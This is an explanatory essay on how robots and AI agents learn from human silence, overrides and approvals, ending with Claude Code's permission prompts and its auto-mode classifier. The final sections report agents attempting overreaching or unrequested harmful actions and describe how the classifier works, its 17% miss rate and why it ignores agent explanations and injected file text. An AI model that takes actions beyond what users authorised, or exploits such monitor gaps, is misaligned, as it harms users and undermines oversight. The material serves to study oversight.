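*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the expected value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as usual, and *V* is the expected value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose a learner can take an action worth 10 or one worth 4, and picks the better one with probability *p*. Its usual behaviour is worth 4 + 6*p*, so the advantage of the better action is 6(1 − *p*). This is 3 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.06 when *p* is 99%. If trainers give praise according to the advantage, their praise will fade as the learner masters the task.

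Silence changes meaning when a trainer starts to praise less. If she at first withholds 10% of her praise and 80% of her criticism, her silence suggests that an action was wrong. If she later withholds 90% of her praise, the likelihood ratio of her silence rises from 0.18 to 1.1. A learner that still uses 0.18 will treat her silence as evidence against actions it has already mastered. Even if it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that an action was right, four silences would bring them down to about even. I-SABL can update its estimate, but only slowly, because it fits one rate of withheld praise and one of withheld criticism to the whole session.

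When a method treats feedback as a fixed score, praise can even discourage the behavior it was meant to reward. In one demonstration, MacGlashan and colleagues used an earlier method, TAMER, to teach a TurtleBot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rapid rewards. After other training, they gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying was.

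Their own algorithm, COACH, changes the learner's behaviour in proportion to the feedback *f*:

change in parameters = learning rate × *f* × ∇π ÷ π,

where π is the probability of the action taken and ∇π is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that action more likely. Any reward strengthens the action, and silence (*f* = 0) changes nothing. Praise can therefore fade without undoing what the learner has learned, but COACH also can't learn anything from a silence that does carry information. It taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, though the only trainer was one of the authors.

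### Language models and missing reactions

The dog, Pac-Man and the TurtleBot each had four or five actions to choose from, and their trainers had agreed to teach them. Users of language models mostly want to get something done, and they may say nothing even when they notice a mistake. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what keeps people from giving chatbots good feedback, participants said it was hard to explain why an answer was wrong.

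Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study reactions such as copying an answer. In their model, a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also inclined to copy that kind of answer. If she likes it with probability *y* and would copy a liked answer with probability *t*, the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

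*y*(1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *yt*).

Suppose a user likes 70% of answers. If she copies 60% of the factual answers she likes, there is still a 48% chance that she liked one she didn't copy. If she copies only 5% of the casual replies she likes, the chance that she liked one she didn't copy is 69%, almost the same as the original 70%.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate *y* and another to estimate *t*. They hid some of the ratings in three public datasets to imitate missing reactions, then tested how well each method recovered the original ratings. Treating every missing reaction as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

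The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes correct estimates of how likely each silent user was to have liked the answer. Copies alone can't guarantee this, because 7% of users will copy an answer whether 70% like it and 10% of those copy it, or 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. I-SABL can use explicit punishments to help distinguish such cases, but a log of copies contains no equivalent.

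Another approach is to learn nothing from silence. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this on a small language model that shopped for simulated users and trained every night on the day's apparent successes. A second model decided whether each user's reaction was a clear verdict. Silence, vague replies and moving on to the next request didn't count. Neither did thanks for trying, which an earlier version of this second model had often mistaken for approval. Three of five shopping agents trained with that version learned from such thanks on the first night and almost stopped buying anything.

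The stricter version kept four of five agents at 53 to 60 points out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 of agents trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the agents that knew the outcomes. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, since agents in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. Clear verdicts can also be wrong. In a customer-service test where users couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task, 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

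Silence can also teach an agent not to ask questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing commercial chatbots, reports that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. Models trained to predict the thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers decided not to train their chatbots directly on those predictions. An agent trained that way could learn to stop checking in even if its users were glad to be asked.

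## Robots that learn from takeovers

A robot can learn more from an override than from silence or a plain refusal. The override shows that the supervisor objected to something, and its timing suggests roughly what. If she takes the controls and finishes the manoeuvre herself, the robot also sees what it could have done instead. Her demonstration can help the robot improve how it acts, and her intervention can help it decide when to ask first. Most of the systems below use takeovers only to improve how they act.

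### Asking when unsure, correcting afterwards

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a robot that does both. It learns from examples that each pair a situation with the action the supervisor chose. A classifier, a program that sorts new cases into known categories, picks an action for each new situation and gives a confidence score. If the score is high enough and the situation resembles earlier examples, the robot acts. Otherwise it stops and asks for a demonstration. Unlike Friday, it waits without a time limit until the supervisor answers or the situation changes into one it can handle. While the robot acts, the supervisor can also correct it by entering the action it should have chosen.

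The robot needs two thresholds, because a classifier can be very confident about situations unlike any it has seen. For similarity, the robot checks whether the distance to the nearest earlier example is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. For confidence, the threshold is the average confidence of the classifier's wrong answers on examples set aside for testing. The robot sets this threshold separately for each boundary between actions, since the classifier may be more reliable about when to turn left than when to turn right.

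Suppose the classifier gets four test examples wrong, with confidences of 55%, 60%, 65% and 80%. The threshold is 65%, so the robot would ask in the first three cases but still act wrongly in the fourth. Chernova and Veloso suggest basing the threshold on the highest of these values where more caution is needed. If the classifier makes no mistakes in the test, the threshold is 0 and only the similarity check can make the robot ask. Neither threshold depends on how much damage a mistake would do, which is half of the rule for deciding whether to act or ask.

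They tested the method on a simulated highway. The robot's car drove at 60 miles an hour among slower cars, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Every version started with the same 300 examples, about a minute of the supervisor's driving. The table compares ways of choosing the rest of the examples. Collisions are measured as the share of time the car spent touching another car in the final test. This would be 30% if the car always drove straight ahead in the middle lane.

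| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Supervisor, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asking and supervisor correcting | 703 | 0% |

The robot was better than its supervisor at finding useful examples, but when it chose them alone, it stopped requesting demonstrations while it was still hitting other cars, because it was confident about those mistakes. When the robot's requests were combined with the supervisor's corrections, the requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last 100.

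Corrections alone also taught the car to avoid all collisions, with about 150 fewer demonstrations than corrections and questions combined. But the car had 278 collisions while learning, compared with 188 when it could also ask questions. Most of the extra questions were about situations it would have handled correctly anyway. Avoiding 90 collisions on a real road would easily justify 150 questions, though collisions in a simulator do no harm.

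When the supervisor corrects an action, the robot links the correction to the situation in which it chose that action, so she has to react before it chooses another. For the version that used only corrections, the researchers slowed the simulation from five frames a second to two so that she could make corrections accurately. She wouldn't have that extra time with a real car. The only supervisor was one of the researchers.

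### Learning from the run-up to a takeover

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) let the robot learn from the whole run, including the parts where nobody intervened. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the supervisor has a standard for good enough driving. She leaves the robot alone while it meets that standard, even if she would have driven differently. As soon as it falls short, she takes over, brings the robot back to a good position and returns control.

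The robot learns a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. A fixed number *B* separates good enough from bad. Each part of a run puts a constraint on *Q*, and a loss measures how far *Q* is from meeting it:

| Part of the run | Reading | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives, no takeover soon after | Good enough | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* | max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*) |
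| Last stretch before a takeover | Bad | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* | max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) |
| Supervisor drives | Demonstration | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ | Σ max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) |

The total loss is the first two kinds of loss plus λ times the third, where λ sets how much the demonstrations count. Spencer and colleagues used *B* = 0 and λ = 1. After each run, the robot adds the new data to all the old data and adjusts *Q* to reduce the total loss.

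Suppose the robot gives driving straight on a cost of −0.4. If the supervisor lets it continue, the loss is 0. If she takes over a moment later, the loss is 0.4, and the robot will raise the cost of driving straight on in such places. Now suppose she steers left, which the robot had given a cost of 0.3, while straight on was 0.1 and right was 0.5. The loss is 0.2, because only straight on looked better than what she did. (As printed, the total loss is also 0 if *Q* is 0 everywhere, which would make all actions equal. Training must avoid that solution somehow, for example by requiring a margin between good and bad.)

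An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from the takeovers. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, gives an example where this fails. A robot can turn left or right at a junction, and turning left always takes it somewhere the supervisor has to rescue it from. With HG-DAgger, the robot copies her rescues, so it learns to get out of that place but not to avoid it. EIL marks the left turn as bad, so the robot learns to turn right.

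The first two rows of the table don't need a demonstration. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot can learn good-enough behaviour even if the supervisor can only press an emergency stop. Their proof shows that, with enough rounds of training, at least one version of the robot will have a loss close to the best that any single *Q* could have achieved over all the rounds. This guarantee covers only how well the robot fits the labels, so if the labels mark the wrong actions as bad, the robot will learn to avoid the wrong actions.

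### A small car and a sharp corner

The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and in a real building. The car chose from 64 short paths, using features such as how sharply each path curved and how close it came to obstacles. The researchers marked the last 15 actions before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car's planner looks 15 steps ahead, so when the car gets into trouble, it has usually been planning to go there for about 15 steps.

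In simulation, a program with its own cost function acted as the supervisor and took over when the cost of the car's action rose above a limit. EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger and two other methods, both in a straight hallway and at a right turn. When the researchers varied the limit, an intermediate value worked best. If the limit was too low, the supervisor had to do more of the driving and the car saw fewer kinds of situation, while if it was too high, the supervisor almost never took over and the car had too little to learn from.

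On the real car, a person supervised the right turn. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car stopped colliding. Jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changes. The last two columns describe the car after 24 rounds of training.

| Method | Samples of supervisor driving | All samples | Jerkiness | Distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying complete demonstrations | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
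| Copying takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

Copying complete demonstrations never stopped the collisions. HG-DAgger stopped them with half as many samples as EIL, but its car weaved from side to side because most of its examples were abrupt recoveries. EIL's steering was 38% less jerky and close to the human driver's, though its car passed slightly nearer to obstacles.

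In the published reviews of Spencer and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the comparison a bit unfair because HG-DAgger had received fewer samples. That objection applies to the collision figures, but both methods had 24 rounds of training before the researchers measured jerkiness. The same reviewer pointed out that the supervisor has to watch the whole time. Spencer and colleagues describe a few hundred samples as about one minute of driving. At that rate, the supervisor also spent between two and three minutes watching, ready to take over, during the remaining 809 samples.

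That isn't much for one corner, but the researchers had told her to step in as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. Another reviewer asked what would happen if the stretch marked as bad were the wrong length. According to the paper, a poor choice makes EIL gradually worse until it performs like HG-DAgger.

### Blaming the right action

Suppose a robot takes 10 actions a second and makes a mistake at action 100. If its supervisor needs one second to react, she takes over after action 110. A robot that treats its latest action as the mistake will be off by ten actions, and may learn to avoid a harmless action or even a sensible attempt to recover.

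Marking the last 15 actions as bad covers actions 96 to 110, which include the mistake at action 100, the four actions before it and the ten after. But if the supervisor takes two seconds to step in, the marked actions are 106 to 120, so EIL records the mistake as good enough. Marking the last 30 actions would include the mistake in both cases, but would also mark 29 other actions as bad.

More takeovers can correct some of this. If the robot drives down a straight corridor before many different manoeuvres, and only one in twenty ends in a takeover, most of its corridor driving will count as good enough. More takeovers don't help when an action always comes just before the mistake. If the robot always slows down before cutting a corner, it can't tell from takeovers alone whether the supervisor objects to the slowing or the cutting.

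Some mistakes also take much longer to become visible. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its robot model π∗0.6 (2025) gives the example of a robot making espresso. If the robot picks up the portafilter, the handle that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle, it will struggle later to fit it into the machine. A supervisor who takes over at that point corrects the fitting, although the mistake was in the grasp.

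A supervisor may also take over too early because she doesn't trust the robot. Suppose 5% of a robot's manoeuvres are wrong. If a supervisor overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, 68% of her overrides correct a real mistake. If she distrusts the robot and overrides 95% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, only 14% of her overrides correct a real mistake. Under EIL, six in seven of the stretches marked as bad would contain no mistake.

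Her overrides can mislead the robot about how to act, but they are still good evidence about when it should ask rather than act alone. She doesn't want it to do these manoeuvres by itself, whether or not it can, so a competence-aware system would lower its autonomy level.

A takeover also doesn't prove that the robot's way was worse. One reviewer considered a supervisor who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Her demonstrations contradict each other, because each requires its own side to score better. The loss is lowest when the two sides score equally, so a car that picks from a fixed list of paths can still use either. But a robot that averages her steering angles would drive straight into the obstacle. In Chernova and Veloso's method, the contradiction keeps the robot's confidence low, so it asks again every time it meets an obstacle. They also built an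 extension that recognises when several actions are equally acceptable.

EIL treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the robot's behavior was good enough, even when the supervisor isn't watching. Suppose a robot cuts a corner 100 times, and the supervisor watches 40 of those times and takes over each time. EIL will label cutting the corner as bad in 40 runs and good enough in 60, so the *Q* that breaks the fewest constraints will rate it as good enough. As with trainers who say nothing, the robot should give the supervisor's silence less weight unless it knows she is watching.

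Inconsistent supervision also impairs learning. In the 2021 version, the supervisor for a simulated racing game was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first, but both soon stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

### Coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes

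Current robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trains such a model on its own attempts and on takeovers by remote operators. In each round, the robot attempts a task many times and people label each attempt a success or a failure. An operator watches some attempts and can take over to prevent a failure or show how to recover from one.

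This method, RECAP, doesn't use the time of the takeover to decide which actions were bad. It trains a second model to look at the camera images and predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. It then judges each action by what happens over the next 50 steps, which is one second at the robot's control rate:

advantage = steps remaining now − steps remaining 50 steps later − 50.

If the prediction falls from 1,000 to 930, the advantage is +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it falls only to 980, the advantage is −30. If the robot grasps the portafilter badly and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. The grasp receives the negative advantage even if the operator takes over a minute later, as long as the second model was trained on enough bad grasps to detect one.

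RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a cutoff and "negative" otherwise. The cutoff usually makes about 40% of the robot's actions positive. The robot's model trains on all the actions with their labels, then runs with the label set to "positive", so it learns from its bad attempts without repeating them.

The operator's actions always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but add that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In their view, corrections help with large mistakes, but the robot has to learn fine details such as speed from its own practice.

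Each round of cardboard box assembly consisted of 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but doubled after the second. The robot then folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, training on the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

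The experiments don't show how much of this came from the takeovers. Two robots trained without any. One, folding T-shirts and shorts, succeeded more than 90% of the time after one round of 300 attempts. The other learned not to fold a shirt with the collar facing down, and reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts.

Companies also use takeovers to keep robots working for paying customers. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), two of Physical Intelligence's partners describe robots that run on π0.6, a related model. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, where remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's data to the model's early training halved interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people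 controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses data from its interventions to train the model's next version.

These robots do useful work before they are fully reliable, and the takeovers rescue the orders and provide training data. But the number of interventions depends on the staff as well as the robot, and would fall even without better robots if specialists accepted untidier folds or had more robots to watch. The fall in missed grasps is better evidence that the robot improved, since it depends less on when people choose to step in.

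According to *ROVE* (2026), people controlling humanoid robots often correct them clumsily, and a robot that copies these corrections can become hesitant or learn errors. ROVE instead trains a model to judge which parts of the mixed data are worth learning from.

*BEE* (2026) deals with corrections that are precise in one direction and arbitrary in another. It predicts how a person would correct each movement and how much those corrections vary, then weights each direction by one divided by the variance. If people's corrections vary by 1 millimetre in height but 5 millimetres sideways, height counts 25 times as much. BEE averaged 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

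In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person also explains each correction in words, such as how the robot should have closed a lid. A vision-language model uses this to propose explanations that could apply to other objects and scenes. With only five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. A sentence of explanation takes the supervisor a few seconds and could resolve several of the ambiguities above, including whether she saw a mistake or was just nervous.

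### Acting better without learning when to ask

RECAP changes only how the robot acts. It has no step where the robot asks for help, so the operator has to notice when it needs some. BEE, ROVE and OopsieRecover also use corrections to improve the robot's movements. *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* quotes the company as saying its robots could in future "explicitly request help or advice in unfamiliar situations". Chernova and Veloso's much simpler robot already asked for help, and each correction changed both its choice of actions and its thresholds for asking.

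*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of the task, called a bottleneck, and hand back control once it is through. The method therefore gives more weight in training to the movements that get the robot through. A robot could use the same data to predict where a takeover is likely and call an operator before it gets there. One operator could then look after several robots without watching them all. Chernova and Veloso report using their method to teach several robots at once, since each one stops when it is unsure.

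But retraining makes old takeovers less useful for deciding when to ask. Suppose a warehouse robot handles four fragile parcels a day and gets a new model every ten working days. Each model then handles only 40 fragile parcels, but it would need to handle 59 without an override to show, at 95% confidence, that its override rate is below 5%. The robot could carry over the previous model's record by assuming that the new model is at least as good. That assumption can be wrong, since the box-assembling robot got slower after its first round of training.

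Old demonstrations remain more useful than old silence when the robot's model changes. When the supervisor packs a fragile parcel herself, she shows an acceptable way to do it, and engineers can check whether any later model would do something similar. Chernova and Veloso's robot makes this check when it recalculates its thresholds, by testing each new classifier on actions the supervisor has already demonstrated. If she had only watched without stepping in, her silence would show only that she accepted the old model's actions, not that she would accept the new one's.

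## Claude Code: what approvals and interruptions mean in mass use

A coding agent can ask its user for permission hundreds of times a day, while a warehouse robot may get only a few takeovers. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network, so those actions are at the approved-beforehand level. Users can also turn the prompts off, which makes the agent's actions supervised if the user watches and unsupervised otherwise.

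### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users both approve everything automatically and interrupt the agent more often than newer users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops working), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

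An agent that counted every interruption as a mistake would conclude that it was getting worse. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The agent then receives the same objection as an override instead of a disapproval. If users interrupted only in sessions with automatic approval, and all sessions were equally long, they would have interrupted about 25% of the turns in those sessions at first and about 22% later. The growth in automatic approval would then explain the whole increase in interruptions. People also interrupt in manual mode, so the first assumption is too strong, but the calculation shows how far the interruption rate can rise without any change in the agent's work.

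Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and they differ from new users in more than experience. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months after that date, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic could tell that fewer interventions coincided with better work in this case only because it measured success separately, by having Claude judge whether each task had succeeded.

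### What users object to

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or correct something | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| The user had changed her requirements | 5% |

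The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions and don't imply any fault in the agent's work. Even the first row includes both mistakes and cases where the agent lacked facts it had no way of knowing. An agent that learned to avoid whatever it was doing before each interruption would often unlearn useful behavior.

An interruption that corrects no mistake can still show what the agent should leave to a person, as a takeover of a robot can. For example, a user who stops the agent so she can deploy the software herself shows that she wants to control deployment.

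Developers' reasons for interrupting an agent can also indicate where it should check in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Of those who had stepped in because the agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. The survey found similar links for misunderstandings and unrequested changes, but none for risky commands.

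Developers usually object to a coding agent's work after it finishes rather than by interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. An agent that learned only from interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections. A language model sorted the turns, and early adopters who publish their logs may be unusually demanding, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the figures are off by a good deal.

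### Nearly every prompt approved

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it presented before starting work. Users have more to disagree with in a plan because it describes a whole approach, and refusing one is also how they ask for changes. Even so, the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

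The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, either because the agent had improved or because its users had become less careful.

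Some evidence supports the second explanation, which people in the field call approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the agent kept making similar requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

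Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing the risks evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

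Some users can't judge a prompt even if they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage to files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Approving that prompt shows at most that the user was willing to run a script with that name.

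The 97% covers only the prompts that appeared, and many users have also written rules that stop prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice amounts to the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

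These rules have the same problem as Friday's tick-box for "similar situations". A user who is tired of approving a harmless Python script may allow all Python scripts, which gives the agent written permission for actions she never considered, such as deleting her files.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

To measure how carefully people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

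The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures allow a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers mostly caught the same dangers as auto mode, but far fewer of them. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

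The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' drop is probably due to fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, but the setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own projects may therefore do better than the testers. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making its own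 product the default, and used clearly dangerous commands, which may have favored an automated check.

Anthropic's data from real use has different weaknesses. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model judged the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

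If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, asking them is seldom worth the time. In the earlier calendar example, asking broke even when the chance of an error was 1 in 120. That threshold rises to about 1 in 16 if the supervisor catches 13.6% of errors, and to 1 in 6 if the supervisor catches only 5%, as the testers did after 50 prompts. If an action is wrong that often, it needs a better check or the agent shouldn't attempt it.

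### What an approval is worth

The tester study can also help estimate what an agent should conclude from an approval or a refusal. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is about 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (0.97 ÷ 0.864). A refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one (0.136 ÷ 0.03).

This calculation combines figures from two groups. The 97% comes from ordinary users and covers all their prompts, nearly all of them presumably safe, while the 86.4% comes from the paid testers. If the testers approved 99% of safe commands, they would be 13.6 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so the figure for refusals is uncertain. The figure for approvals is much more reliable, because even if the testers approved every safe command, they would be only 1.16 times (1 ÷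 0.864) as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled email and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond it. The participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others.

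| Whose answers | Right actions approved | Wrong actions approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | How many times likelier a refusal is for a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users and testers | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| The same, early in a session | 97% | 83% | 1.17 | 5.7 |
| The same, after 50 prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| Yan's participants | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10 |

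The second and third rows assume that the approval rate for safe commands doesn't change during a session.

Yan's participants had favourable conditions. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Some of the "wrong" actions were welcome. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rate for wrong actions falls to 32%. So approvals can be stronger evidence than the Claude Code figures suggest, but even in this study a single approval is modest evidence.

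The agent also has to consider how rare dangerous commands are. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds that a command is safe start at 999 to 1. Approval raises them to about 1,120 to 1, and refusal lowers them to about 220 to 1, so more than 99% of refused commands would still be safe. A user may refuse a safe command because it is unnecessary or because she prefers another approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, which would make refusals much more useful.

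Repeated approvals add little evidence, for the same reason that a long silence adds little when the trainer may have left the room. Suppose that the testers who missed the dangerous command never read prompts, while the others always do. A user who never reads prompts will approve the same dangerous command all 20 times. Twenty approvals from a randomly chosen user therefore have a combined ratio of at most 1.16. Treating the approvals as independent and multiplying 20 ratios of 1.12 would give about 10.

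### Auto mode

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and later for new interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, except very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. It then allows most file reading and most edits inside the project folder. A second language model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and most uses of the network.

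The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might talk it into a bad decision, and it doesn't read the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could have hidden instructions there. It judges what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, even "you can force-push" (overwrite a code branch's history) is too vague unless the user names the branch. The approval then covers one action, unless the user makes clear that it is a standing permission.

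The review has two stages. The first is quick and tends to block when there is doubt. The second reasons at length about the actions the first flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions that agents attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

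Together, those two rates imply that the classifier is about 6 times as likely to pass a harmless action as an overreaching one, and about 200 times as likely to block an overreaching action as a harmless one. Its decisions are far more informative than the user's answers, though the rates again come from different datasets.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat her approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for a new one. Friday's decision trees over-generalised in much the same way when they cancelled the division director's meeting.

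When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. Users can override many of the default blocks, such as those on production changes, by asking for the specific action. They can't override others, such as the block on sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. The classifier should never approve that, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or do it herself. Users and companies can also add their own prohibitions.

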